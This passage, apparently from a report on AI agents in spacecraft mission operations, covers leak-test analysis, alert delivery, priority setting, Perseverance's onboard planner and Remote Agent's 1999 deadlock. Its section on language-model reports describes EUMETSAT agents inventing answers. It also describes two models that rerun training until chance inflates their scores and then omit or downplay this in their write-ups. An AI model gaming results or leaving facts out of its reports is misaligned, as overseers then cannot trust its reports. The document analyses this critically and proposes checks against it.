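This is an average, and a steady leak would produce it as easily as a fast loss that was dying away. With the extra instruction, IBRA also records that the pressure reached 187 psi at the midpoint, after 1.25 hours:

(190 − 187) / 1.25 = 2.4 psi per hour

(187 − 185) / 1.25 = 1.6 psi per hour

The loss slowed by a third. Flow through a hole of fixed size depends on the pressure in the tank, which hardly changed, so such a hole would have leaked only about 1% more slowly in the second half of the test.

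The gas may have cooled after the fill. Compressing gas into a tank warms it, and its pressure then drops as it cools, quickly at first and then more slowly. Cooling by about 8 °C would account for the whole 5 psi drop. Alternatively, some equipment may have drawn nitrogen early in the test, or a valve may have been slow to seal.

If the tank had a hole, it would lose roughly another 40 psi over the next day. If the loss instead keeps slowing by a third every 75 minutes, the pressure will settle near 181 psi. So the controller should check the tank's temperature, look for valves that opened during the test, and let the test run past 185 psi. If the rate of loss levels off above zero, the tank also has a leak.

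But cooling alone can't explain why the tank needs refilling day after day. If the pressure settles during the test but the refills continue afterwards, the leak may be in a pipe that the test isolated from the tank.

The extra point also depends on an accurate sensor. A steady loss would have put the pressure at 187.5 psi after 1.25 hours, so a sensor error of half a psi could account for the entire apparent slowdown. A controller cannot tell this from a report that says only "loss slowing". She needs the three readings, their times and the sensor's accuracy.

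Adding a point can have side effects too. Suppose the limit for reporting a leak is 1.8 psi per hour. The original test, at 2 psi per hour, would report a leak. With the new point, IBRA would report a leak halfway through and no leak at the end. Controllers should therefore be able to replay changed instructions on old data before they rely on them.

### From log entries to the handover

Flight controllers keep a console log, a running record of what happens on their shift. Malin's team built a logger that stored each entry separately, with its time, so others could search by topic, author, discipline or activity. For common entries, a menu filled in the text and marked where it belonged in the handover report. The logger then assembled the report, and the controller could add comments. The team planned to have IBRA write the routine entries from telemetry. *A Data-Based Console Logger for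 Mission Operations Team Coordination* (Thronesbery, Malin and colleagues, 2004) extended the concept to exploration missions, in which communication delays make it harder for flight controllers to coordinate.

This saves controllers from writing everything twice, but the handover report can contain only what someone logged. People rarely log an idea they considered and dropped. For the nitrogen tank, the next shift needs to know that cooling is the leading explanation, that nobody has ruled out a leak in the pipes, and that the test should continue until the rate levels off. A handover form can include fields for open explanations, the evidence against each, and temporary changes to the equipment or the agent.

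Four flight controllers evaluated the logger by trying its functions during a demonstration and then giving interviews, while the team videotaped them to see where the software was slow or awkward. The team wanted to find improvements, and Malin ruled out a comparison with other software. An exercise like this can reveal problems such as a confusing menu, but it provides no evidence that the logger makes handovers more complete, saves time or prevents errors, because nobody handed over a real shift and there was no comparison. To test that, researchers could give one group of incoming controllers a handover report from the new system and another group a report from the old one, both for the same simulated anomaly, then count the important facts each group misses.

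### Getting an alert to the right person

Another Johnson team worked on delivery. Three engineers looked after a water recovery system while doing other jobs. The Prime engineer responded to problems first, the Backup took over if the Prime could not, and the Coordinator oversaw both. Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, in *Helping Humans*, describe the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI) system, which gave each engineer a personal liaison agent called ARIEL. An urgent problem went through these steps:

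1. A detection program watched the data from the control software and broadcast an event when it recognized a pattern, such as a loss of communication. It had its own computing resources so that it would not slow down time-critical control.
2. Each ARIEL checked the event against the organization's rules about who must know what, and against its user's current role and preferences.
3. ARIEL then chose how to deliver the news. A Prime engineer who was logged in saw a change on the screen, and one who was offline got a pager message. The Backup's ARIEL just logged the event, so she could go on with her work.
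4. A planner added the repair to the Prime's schedule, and ARIEL asked the Prime to acknowledge it. If there was no answer, ARIEL asked again more urgently.
5. When the time limit passed, the planner gave the task to the Backup, whose ARIEL notified her.

The design required an acknowledgment only for time-critical tasks. For routine tasks, ARIEL inferred progress from other evidence, preferably the effect of the work on the equipment. Weaker evidence included the engineer's arrival at the lab or just the scheduled time. The designers also planned a service to check who was authorized to send commands, but had not yet built it.

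The team began using DCI in the water lab on January 28, 2004. At about 5:30 that morning, communication with the control software broke down, which suspended the software until someone could reset it. DCI sent a page, but nobody received it because the battery in the group's only pager was dead. Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues report in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* that the Prime engineer did not learn of the problem until arriving at work at 9:00. People who reached the lab earlier had noticed it but did not call because they assumed the page had arrived.

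Passing the task to the Backup did not help, because the Backup had no pager either. The team bought pagers for everyone, decided to send critical alerts through several channels, and reminded people to phone even if DCI had sent a page. A specification can be stricter and treat an alert as undelivered until a person acknowledges it.

In March the team simulated the same failure twice. The second time, the engineers did not know when it would come, and both the Prime and the Backup were in meetings, but they still solved the problem in about an hour. They found the pager messages hard to understand without the other information in DCI. An alert should make sense to someone who cannot look up anything else.

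ARIEL's choice of channel depended on accurate information about where people were. The deployed version inferred each person's location from their last login, and when someone logged out, it sometimes reverted their recorded location to an earlier one. Such an error could send an alert to an empty office.

By the time of the paper, DCI had supported seven tests of the water system and reported three losses of communication. This record is too small to establish how reliable DCI was, and the researchers call their evidence of faster recovery anecdotal. The tests also differed from mission control, where someone is always at the console. DCI's approach better suits the on-call engineers and Team 4, whose members work away from the consoles.

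### Floods, false alarms and silence

In the cooling failure described earlier, a crew on the way to Mars would have faced more than 30 alarms in half an hour. An agent can help by grouping alarms caused by the same fault. But a wrong grouping can hide the most important clue, in that case a loop that stayed too cold. If an agent had grouped that reading under "pump shutdown", the controllers might have taken longer to suspect the valve. The agent should group only the alarms that the suspected fault would cause, list them under the alert, and show anything unexpected separately.

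False alarms lead people to hesitate before responding. Two of the three losses of communication that DCI reported were false. The Coordinator could trigger this alarm by accident while working on the control system, so the Prime engineers learned to check whether the Coordinator was in the lab, and to call before responding. The engineers told false alarms from real ones themselves, using DCI's display of people's locations, although Schreckenghost and colleagues say that DCI was effective at this. An alert could include the location information, for instance "the Coordinator is logged in at the water lab".

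Even accurate reports take time to read. According to Scott, Cowart and Stevens, voice traffic and log entries for the Space Station have grown by orders of magnitude as control centers, crews and experiments have multiplied. Before DCI, the engineers who supervised Johnson's water system interrupted their other work three or four times a day, including weekends, to check on it. An agent that sends people 20 messages a day to dismiss would be more disruptive. A team can limit interruptions, for example to two alerts per shift during normal operation, and treat exceeding the limit as a defect. Everything else goes into the live status or the history. During an emergency, the limit should not apply to alerts that require a decision.

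When an agent sends no messages, operators can't tell whether all is well, the agent has crashed, or its messages aren't getting through. A common remedy is a heartbeat, a short message that the agent sends at fixed intervals to show it is running. An agent can keep sending heartbeats while working from data that has stopped updating, so each heartbeat should include the time of the newest measurement the agent has processed and the time of the last command whose effect it confirmed.

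The software that detects a missing heartbeat has to keep running through whatever stops the agent. To save computing resources in the water lab, the DCI team moved most of its programs into one shared process on each computer. They then found that a failure of the data server for the control software would bring down everything in the process that connected to it. They fixed this fault, but a monitor on a separate computer with its own power supply also protects against faults nobody has found yet.

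Users need advance notice of any planned silence. The DCI team, which at first restarted its software three or four times a week, began warning users before each shutdown. For a spacecraft, the ground monitor also needs the contact schedule and the signal delay, or it will raise an alarm every time the spacecraft passes behind a planet. An agent that gives up on a problem should always tell the team, and that message needs its own requirements.

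### When a language model writes the report

A language-model agent can summarize thousands of measurements in a readable paragraph and answer questions about them. EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, has experimented with using such agents to maintain its mission control software. It had them work with simulators and test systems rather than live spacecraft.

*A Scalable Architecture for Integrating AI and Non-AI Agents* (Feiteirinha, Vicente and Palladino, 2025) describes agents that check incoming anomaly reports for gaps. Maintenance engineers start from these reports, which often lack information they need. An engineer can also ask in plain language about a sudden drop in a measurement. One agent looks up the documentation, while another finds the time of the drop and any other measurements that changed with it. If the engineer asks, a third agent sets up a simulation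 with the same conditions.

Another EUMETSAT agent, Sara, tries to reproduce anomalies. It reads the problem report, works out the steps, runs them on a simulator or test system and posts the result. *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) shows three examples. In one, Sara checked that the simulator was running, fetched its logs and searched them for the fault. In another, it identified a request that its tools could not handle. Feiteirinha and colleagues report that reproducing an anomaly now takes hours instead of days "in many cases", but they give no case count or measured comparison.

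Other EUMETSAT agents made things up. Mofie, which answers questions from manuals and old problem reports, gave good answers in two of four published examples. In the third, it described a procedure for the wrong system, although the user still found the answer useful. In the fourth, it invented results because its documents did not contain the information. Fiona, an agent that operates the control system and simulator, failed to retrieve a requested measurement and gave a false answer.

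Feiteirinha and colleagues found that invented answers were rare for precise requests, such as the current value of a measurement, and more common for open questions about causes. Fiona's error is an exception, since the request was precise. Vicente and colleagues blame the error on the long conversation before it and the model's limited intelligence. The agents used fairly small models that EUMETSAT could run on its own computers, and much stronger ones are now available.

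Stronger models still produce misleading reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better method for training AI. Sol achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their working notes show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

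Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted important facts, so people had to check every result. The evidence comes from two models on one task, which was very different from spacecraft operations. The models were also trying to beat a score, unlike an agent reporting on a tank. But a management agent may well have a target, such as keeping equipment available or closing anomalies, and a report that makes its work look successful would help it meet that target.

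Every factual statement in such an agent's report should therefore link to the telemetry behind it. For example, "the loss slowed from 2.4 to 1.6 psi per hour" would link to the three pressure readings and their times. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should insert the measurements. If the software can't find a value, the report should mark it as unavailable. A separate program can repeat the calculation and flag any disagreement before a controller reads the report.

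Readers can use links to the underlying readings to catch invented numbers, but not omitted results. Suppose an agent runs the leak test four times, measures losses of 2.0, 1.9, 0.4 and 2.1 psi per hour, and reports only that "a test showed a loss of 0.4 psi per hour, within limits". The statement is true, and its link leads to genuine readings. The report also needs a list of every test the agent started, compiled from the command log by software outside the agent, so that readers can see there were three other runs.

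No program can recompute the agent's assessment, such as "probably cooling", so the report should label it as the agent's judgment, link to the evidence for and against it, and name a measurement that could prove it wrong. The label should stay attached when the text enters the history. EUMETSAT's system logs its conversations to build a searchable knowledge base, and without labels, someone searching it a year later could mistake an agent's wrong guess for an established fact.

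### Sample requirements (author's own)

All time limits and counts are illustrative.

1. In 20 unannounced trials with the first recipient's device switched off, every alert about a fault with a time to effect under 4 hours shall receive an acknowledgment from a qualified person within 10 minutes. The recipient shall be able to state the problem and the decision required from the alert alone.
2. In separate trials, testers shall stop the agent, freeze its incoming telemetry and cut its communication link. Each time, a monitor on a separate computer shall alert the responsible controller within 2 minutes of the first missed or outdated heartbeat.
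3. For 200 reports from simulated anomalies, a program independent of the agent shall recompute every number from the linked telemetry and find no disagreement. Each report's list of tests shall match the command log, including tests that the agent repeated or abandoned.

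## Giving the agent the team's priorities

A management agent often has too little power, time or data capacity for all its tasks, so it needs the team's priorities. The team rarely agrees on these during an anomaly, when engineers want diagnostic data, scientists want their observations, and safety staff want to keep energy and time in reserve.

The team's priorities also change as the investigation proceeds. A heater check that could wait last week becomes urgent when the heater's readings look wrong, then less urgent once the engineers have their data. *Trouble at Mars* (Wall, 2026) reports that an antenna problem halted the scientific work of NASA's Perseverance rover in November, and that a reaction wheel problem halted the Odyssey orbiter's. Teams at NASA were investigating both problems, and the agency hoped the two spacecraft could resume work by the end of the month (NASA, 2026).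 An agent still using the previous week's priorities would have continued to put observations first.

### How Mars rover teams work out what they want

For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), Chan, Argueta and colleagues interviewed ten people who had operated the Curiosity rover, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. The researchers wanted to learn how operators could communicate their intentions to more autonomous spacecraft. They found that a lot depended on people in coordinating roles, which the missions had created months after operations began, when the need became obvious.

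The researchers named the roles these coordinators play. An "intent translator" explains to engineers why the scientists want an observation. A "constraints highlighter" points out that a plan uses too much power and something must be cut. A "day trader" anticipates arguments and proposes compromises early. An "urgency umpire" gets everyone to deal first with whatever cannot wait. One interviewee described telling colleagues that an observation was a high priority because the team would need it for a decision the next morning. This reason is more useful than a rank because, if the rover can't make the observation tonight, there may be no point in making it tomorrow afternoon, however high it ranks.

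Scientists also begin planning with only rough ideas of what they want, and refine them by comparing possible plans with their colleagues as new data arrive. Chan and colleagues argue that this contradicts a common assumption in research on autonomous planners that people can state their intent perfectly in advance. Their evidence is ten interviews, nine with staff of a single laboratory, which is a small basis for a general claim. But the claim fits anomaly response well, because a team that doesn't yet know the cause of a fault can't know what it will want to measure next.

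For *Soft Skills for Hard Missions* (2026), Chan, Kim and colleagues watched the Perseverance team plan for five Martian days. They recorded about 45 people and sorted 585 exchanges into 19 kinds of behavior. The largest group, at 39%, kept the team moving toward its deadline, for instance by narrowing the options or checking that someone had made a change correctly. People spent more effort clarifying objectives when the goals or the rover's state were uncertain, although the paper gives no figures for this. The team had about two years of practice by then, so a team facing an unfamiliar anomaly would probably need even more clarification. An agent working for such a team should expect incomplete instructions and frequent revisions.

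### Five ways to state a priority

| Form | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Heating, then the diagnostic test, then science | How much more one task matters than the next, and whether one is useless without another |
| Weights | Heating 10, test 6, science 3 | Limits on what the agent may trade away |
| Hard constraint | Keep the battery above 40% | What to do if the battery is already at 39% |
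| Stated purpose | Find out by 09:00 whether the heater draws too much current | How much energy and risk the answer is worth |
| Standing guidance | Ask before dropping any diagnostic test | Situations its author did not foresee |

An agent that adds up weights can reach absurd conclusions, even though weights look more precise than a ranked list. For example, four observations at 3 points each can outweigh the heating the spacecraft needs to survive. Survival should therefore be a hard constraint. Too many hard constraints, however, leave the agent with no acceptable plan and no indication of which one to relax.

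If the agent knows why the team wants a measurement, it can look for another way to get the same information. For example, if the sensor that measures electrical current fails, the agent may be able to answer the question about the heater from the heater's temperature and the battery's voltage. A conventional planner can't use a purpose written in ordinary language until someone translates it into deadlines and dependencies. A language-model agent can, but it may misread the purpose, so it should restate it in terms of what it will measure and by when.

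Standing guidance tells the agent how to act whenever a certain kind of situation comes up. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) presents a language for this guidance and an early prototype, TIGER, in which software agents directed simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane. A supervisor could require an agent to get permission before abandoning a survey with a priority above 3, or to consult a person when choosing the site of a base. A rule could also apply only in certain circumstances, such as while the agent was in radio contact. A spacecraft's agent needs conditional rules like this, along with a rule for the hours when it can't reach anyone.

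TIGER's supervisors rated tasks from 0 to 10. Emergencies had a severity on the same scale, and under one sample rule, agents would respond to a medical emergency affecting more than 10 people if its severity exceeded the priority of their current task. This works only if everyone uses the scale the same way. If a survey team rated all its tasks 9, its trucks would ignore every emergency rated 9 or lower. The same could happen on a spacecraft if each discipline rated its own tasks, so one person should compare the ratings before the agent uses them.

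### Four tasks and 500 watt-hours

Suppose that a spacecraft can spend 500 watt-hours before its next recharge, not counting its reserve. The team has ranked four tasks:

| Rank | Task | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survival heating | 200 |
| 2 | Diagnostic test | 180 |
| 3 | Sending the test data | 150 |
| 4 | Science observation | 120 |

Together they need 650 watt-hours. A simple agent works down the list and skips whatever does not fit:

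- Heating: 500 − 200 = 300 left
- Test: 300 − 180 = 120 left
- Sending the data: needs 150, so the agent skips it
- Science: 120 − 120 = 0 left

The agent has completed three of the four tasks and used all the energy, but the engineers have learned nothing because the test data are still on the spacecraft.

Weighting the tasks does not help. If they are worth 10, 6, 5 and 3 points, the agent's best choice is still heating, test and science, for 19 points. The second-best choice, for 18 points, is heating, transmission and science, but without the test the spacecraft would have no test data to transmit.

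Shortening the test to 150 watt-hours solves the problem:

200 + 150 + 150 = 500

The first three tasks now fit, and the science observation waits for the next recharge. To find this plan, the agent needed two facts: the test is useless until its data reach Earth, and a shorter test would do. An agent with only the first fact would calculate that the full test and the transmission need 330 watt-hours, with 300 left after heating. It would drop both, run the science observation and leave 180 watt-hours unused.

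Only the engineers can judge whether a test that is one-sixth shorter is good enough. If the fault appears only after the equipment has warmed up, cutting the last 30 watt-hours could miss it. Unless the engineers have already told the agent whether the shorter test is enough, it should ask before starting the test. It could offer two plans: shorten the test and send the data today, or run the full test and the science today and send the data after the recharge. While it waits for an answer, it can run the heating, which both plans include, but it should delay the science observation, which would use energy needed for the transmission.

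### Completing a controller's command

The management agent in Malin's 2003 demonstration, ISMA, could ask this kind of question. The controller could order the nitrogen leak test without saying when or under what conditions to run it. ISMA first asked whether to run the test now or plan it for later. If the controller chose now, ISMA checked whether the oxygen generation system's state allowed the test. If that system was shut down, ISMA reported that the test could go ahead and asked for approval. Otherwise, it could ask the controller to wait until the system reached a steady state.

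The controller could approve, refuse or abort the test. After approval, ISMA started the test but could also abort it if the conditions for it changed or a higher-priority action became necessary. Malin's team described this as moving from "loose commanding" to a complete plan.

ISMA weighed the controller's needs against its own goals when deciding whether to act. This is reasonable for an agent that keeps people supplied with air, but a controller could be surprised that her order does not automatically take priority. An agent that kept aborting a leak test to refill the tank would prevent the team from finding the leak. The specification should therefore list the goals that may interrupt a test the controller has approved, and require the agent to report which goal caused it to abort.

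The demonstration followed a script in a simulation. It showed that the software could carry out the steps, but not that busy controllers would prefer answering questions to filling in a form.

Questions also take much longer to answer over long distances. At Mars, with a two-way signal time of 41 minutes, ISMA's two questions would delay the test by 82 minutes even if the controller answered at once. A controller on Earth can avoid this delay by answering in advance, for example by ordering the test "as soon as the oxygen system is shut down, but no later than 18:00". Software on the ground can prompt her for these details before she sends the command.

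### Perseverance's On Board Planner

The best operational evidence comes from the Perseverance rover. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the On Board Planner, which has decided when the rover carries out its tasks since October 5, 2023. Until then, the team on Earth fixed the times in advance. Temperatures and task durations on Mars were hard to predict. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that operators therefore used conservative estimates, which restricted the schedule. When a task finished early, the rover sat idle until the next one was due. This wasted energy, because the rover uses more power when awake than it generates and has to nap to recharge.

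The team now sends the rover a list of activities with the conditions for each: when it may run, which activities must come first, and whether it is optional. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), the planner schedules activities one at a time, in an order that the ground team knows. To save computing time, it doesn't move an activity it has already placed to make room for a later one. An early place in the order therefore works much like a high rank. If operators left out a dependency, the planner could make the same mistake as the simple agent with 500 watt-hours.

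During the day, the planner makes small adjustments without making a new schedule. Slides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, or JPL (2022), which operates the rover, describe three. If the rover is idle, the planner checks whether a later activity can start now. If an activity is not ready at its scheduled time, the planner delays it, then drops it if the delay becomes too long.

The planner makes a new schedule when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. It also makes one when the rover wakes up and every hour while the rover is awake. In a conference talk also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports an average of 16 revisions a day.

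Optional activities have the lowest priority and run only if enough time and energy remain. Atmospheric observations work well as optional activities. One scientist was delighted when the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

### What the operators had to change

Operators were used to choosing a time for each activity, but now they had to say which times would be acceptable. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) remark in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that users already knew what they wanted, and "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". The team switched to this style of planning in August 2023, about six weeks before the planner took control.

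*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the team prepared to use the planner. More than 150 people took a seven-session course, and for about the first six months each planning shift included an expert on the planner. Presentations to the scientists stressed that the software would adjust the timing of their activities but that they would still control when those activities were allowed to happen.

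JPL also limited what the planner could do at first. In its first trial on Mars, the planner ran the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved no equipment. In the third, it ran real activities for a whole Martian day. After it took over in October, it could change when activities happened but not their order. Later the team let it change the order and add optional activities. By May 2024, the team was using all the capabilities the operators wanted.

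Operators had to learn how the planner interprets their instructions. A scientist who allows an observation between 10:00 and 14:00 may prefer noon, but the planner starts about nine in ten activities as early as the window permits, even when waiting would save energy. The planner has a setting for a preferred time, but the mission never turned it on because the benefit did not justify the work of testing it and adapting operations to it. Hazelrig and colleagues instead taught users to expect early starts and favored a ground tool that saves energy within the windows users choose.

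Narrow windows caused a different problem. Motors and instruments must warm up before use, and the planner dropped an activity if it predicted that heating would take too long, even when the rover could have managed it. The ground software now checks for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of leeway. When it finds one, it adds a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes and begins heating in time. This uses some energy, but operators don't have to learn how the planner calculates heating.

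The teams also had to compromise over activities the planner handled as a group. At first, the software allowed a group to run only at times that suited every activity in it, so that it would never break a promise to a science team. Everyone found this too strict, so they agreed to a looser rule that should still respect their wishes 99% of the time.

### The measured gains

Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%. In an earlier analysis by Chien of more than 300 Martian days, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities the team had requested directly. Chien thinks the more valuable benefit is that the rover finishes its work with more energy left. The team can then skip days the rover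 would have spent recharging and complete a sequence of observations that depend on one another in fewer days.

Planning on Earth became faster too. By March 2025, the team needed less than six hours on average to plan one Martian day, an hour less than when the planner took over. The mission's original goal was five hours.

The rover's developers and operators supplied most of these figures, and Chien calls the analysis of optional activities informal. Perseverance also crossed different terrain before and after the change, which may explain part of any difference. The 96% partly reflects pessimistic energy forecasts, since the team marked activities as optional when its model predicted there might not be enough energy for them. Even so, by September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days, far more experience than any simulation mentioned here can offer.

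The planner's record provides less evidence about anomaly response. When the rover is in safe mode, the team goes back to fixed command sequences, so the planner is not in use just when priorities change most. The planner also has little control over what the rover does. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the team will not return after a planned drive to find that the rover drilled instead. Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports related to the new system between October 2023 and March 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. The team found most of these problems on the ground, and none forced it to stop using the planner.

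### Who may change the priorities

On Perseverance, one planning team agrees on each list before the rover receives it. During an anomaly in crewed flight, the console controllers, Team 4 and the crew may all want to give the agent orders on the same afternoon. The specification should state who may change what. One possible division is:

- Survival constraints: the flight director, or the crew's commander if there is no time to ask the ground
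- The order of tasks from different disciplines: the flight director or a deputy she names for the anomaly
- The order of tasks within one discipline: the flight controller for that discipline

Anyone else, including the agent, may propose a change. Myers and Morley suggest that an agent could start a dialogue when a person's guidance would interfere with its current goals. Raising the conflict is better than silently obeying the guidance or working around it.

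TIGER settled conflicts by ranking the rules, and the higher rule won. But it detected only direct conflicts, in which one rule recommended an action and another advised against it. With 500 watt-hours, the agent cannot heat the spacecraft and also carry out the orders "run the full test today" and "send the test data today", even though the orders do not contradict each other. To catch such conflicts, the agent has to add up the energy, time and equipment that all its current orders require whenever a new one arrives. Tools that forecast a plan's outcomes can catch other conflicts.

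Following the most recently received order is risky when signals take a long time to arrive. Suppose that at 12:00 the ground sends a Mars crew's agent an order to put a battery test first. At 12:10 the crew notice that the battery is hot and tell the agent to put the test last. The ground's order arrives at 12:20. If the agent follows the order it received last, it starts the test on a hot battery, because the ground sent its order before the crew noticed the heat.

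Version numbers prevent this, because each order names the version of the priority list it changes. The ground's order was meant for version 7, but the crew have since created version 8, so the agent holds the order and tells both sides. It keeps to version 8 until someone with the authority to decide has seen both orders. Locking the battery for one commander would also prevent the clash, but the ground would have to know about the lock before sending its order.

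### Confirming a change

A useful confirmation states what will happen as a result of an order, because repeating the order back proves only that it arrived. If the flight director in the energy example orders that the test data must reach Earth before the next recharge, the agent might reply, "I will shorten the test to 150 watt-hours and send the data today. The science observation will not run before the next recharge." The flight director can see at once whether this is what she meant, and the engineers can object to the shorter test.

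The agent should send the same message to the people whose tasks it will delay or drop. When the signal delay is long, it can apply a change straight away if the change is easy to reverse, and otherwise wait for a reply to its confirmation.

Priorities set during an anomaly also need an end date. Otherwise the agent may keep running a daily heater test for months after the engineers have solved the problem, displacing science that the team has forgotten it postponed. Shortly before the end date, the agent can ask the team whether to extend the temporary priorities. Without an answer, it should return to the normal list only if the team agreed to this beforehand, because the anomaly may still be under way.

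### Sample requirements (author's own)

The numbers are illustrative.

1. In 50 simulated energy shortages, each including a test whose results are useless until the spacecraft transmits them, the agent shall either complete both the test and the transmission or consult the responsible person before starting the test.
2. Testers shall send the agent 40 pairs of conflicting orders. In half of them, the orders shall conflict only because energy or time is short, and in 10 of the pairs the older order shall arrive last. The agent shall detect every conflict, keep its current priorities and alert both senders within 1 minute of receiving the second order.
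3. For each of 30 changes of priority, the agent shall state which tasks it will shorten, delay or drop, and when the change ends. In a simulation of the following 24 hours, its actions shall match the statement unless it has reported a new event that explains the difference.

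## Making the agent's behavior predictable

An agent with the right priorities can still surprise the team. Suppose engineers plan to measure a heater's current at 14:00. At 13:55 the agent finds spare energy and starts an instrument on the same circuit. This is a sensible use of the energy, but the engineers can no longer tell how much of the current goes to the heater. They needed to know only whether the agent might switch anything on that circuit, not everything it would do that day.

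An operator may want to foresee three different things:

- The exact command: the agent will start the instrument at 13:55.
- The range of outcomes: the instrument will run on about seven days in ten, and the battery will end the day between 55% and 70%.
- The limits: the agent will never switch anything on a circuit that someone is testing.

Operators of a conventional spacecraft know exactly which commands it will execute because they wrote them. They cannot know this for an agent that adapts, because it acts on measurements that do not exist yet when the team makes its plans. If operators could foresee every command, they would not need the agent to choose them.

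The agent's designers have to supply both a forecast of the range of its behavior and limits on its actions. The mission team can use the forecast to plan its own work, which it couldn't do from the limits alone because they don't show which of the permitted actions to expect. The limits protect the team in cases the forecast missed, which may include a rare disaster.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

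In May 1999, the Remote Agent software took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe that was testing new technologies. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), who developed the software at NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL, describe it in *Remote Agent Experiment*. Operators gave Remote Agent goals instead of timed commands. In the main test, the only goals were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position from pictures of asteroids and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

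Three programs turned these goals into commands. One of them, the planner, chose the activities and put them in order, leaving some freedom in their start and end times. Its model of the spacecraft specified, for example, that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it, so the planner added the necessary turns. A plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on the spacecraft's processor.

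The executive carried out the plan. It broke each activity into commands and started the next one when the conditions for it were met. If an activity failed, it tried another method or requested a repair from the diagnosis program. When nothing worked, it dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan.

The diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared the executive's commands with the sensor readings. It then looked for a combination of component states that would explain both, such as a valve stuck closed. Any of the three programs could therefore change what the spacecraft did next.

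The developers first aimed to automate as much as possible. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues explain in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that working with ground operators changed the design. Operators could command the spacecraft with goals, timed sequences, or both at once, and could monitor it through occasional alerts or a full stream of debugging data.

Before the flight, the team produced a Predicted Events File, which listed by activity the commands that Remote Agent would probably issue, so that specialists knew roughly when to be at their consoles. During the flight, one display showed the plan as a timeline and recalculated later start times as activities finished early or late. Another used color to show the state of each hardware component. The spacecraft operators were least comfortable with the planner, so the team also ran an identical copy of it on the ground.

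On the first day, the onboard planner followed a different search path than it had in a ground test the day before. The developers admit that this worried them, although they had spent years arguing that operators should not expect complete predictability. The cause was a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the test computer. The plan was correct, but operators can use a copy on the ground to predict what an agent will do only if both have the same inputs, and here nobody had noticed the difference.

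### The deadlock

The test began on Monday, May 17. At about 7:00 a.m. Pacific time the next day, some 20 hours into the test, operators noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. Telemetry showed that the software was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999) reports that the team found the cause by late that afternoon. The executive ran several threads, which are parts of a program that work in parallel. At one point its code lacked a critical section, a safeguard that keeps two threads from interfering with each other. The outcome depended on which thread reached that point first. The threads had arrived in the right order thousands of times in ground tests, but in flight they arrived in the wrong order, and each then waited for a signal from the other.

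The team stopped the test and wrote a fix, but the project's managers decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it. They accepted a new six-hour test, which the team designed and tried out overnight. It ran on Friday, May 21, with a procedure ready in case the threads locked again. The threads did not lock, but a lost message left Remote Agent with an incorrect estimate of the engine's state, which caused no harm. By the developers' count, the two tests together met all the experiment's objectives.

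The operators noticed the deadlock only because they knew from the forecast what should have come next. A simple heartbeat would have shown a healthy agent. The limit on thrusting, "at most 12 hours", was less effective because it was a goal inside Remote Agent, and a frozen executive could not enforce it. The spacecraft's real protection was outside the agent. All of Remote Agent's commands passed through a separate program, and a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's fault protection could shut the agent out.

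Bernard and colleagues argue that Remote Agent was no different in kind from conventional fault protection, because engineers could predict the behavior of both "within an envelope". This is true, but a fixed rule has a much smaller envelope. The developers concede that they had no way to describe how Remote Agent would behave in new situations, so they could not say precisely in which situations it was sure to act correctly.

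Wrong assumptions about the inputs made the envelope even harder to find. The planner's testers assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but some turns took more than an hour. The longer turns were one reason the planner sometimes failed to find a plan in time.

To find out when this could happen, the engineers worked out 25 moments in the two-day test when the plan's structure would change. They tried 88 start times at, near and between those moments, instead of all 172,800 seconds. The results indicated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of start times, and the team prepared for those cases too.

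### Many valid outcomes instead of one

Two decades later, a team at JPL studied what operators would need if such software ran a whole mission. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical probe touring Neptune and its large moon Triton, where a signal takes about four hours to arrive. A rover in trouble can stand still until the ground responds, but a probe flying past a moon cannot stop, so it has to adapt by itself.

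The researchers wrote eight scenarios:

- In two, the probe monitors Neptune's magnetic surroundings and decides which readings to keep in full.
- In three, something interrupts a mapping task: a plume erupts on Triton, a storm appears on Neptune, or the camera resets itself.
- In three, the probe is observing chosen targets. A camera reset forces it to skip the least important ones, a power problem during an engine burn interrupts an observation, or the probe adjusts the camera's exposure to reduce noise.

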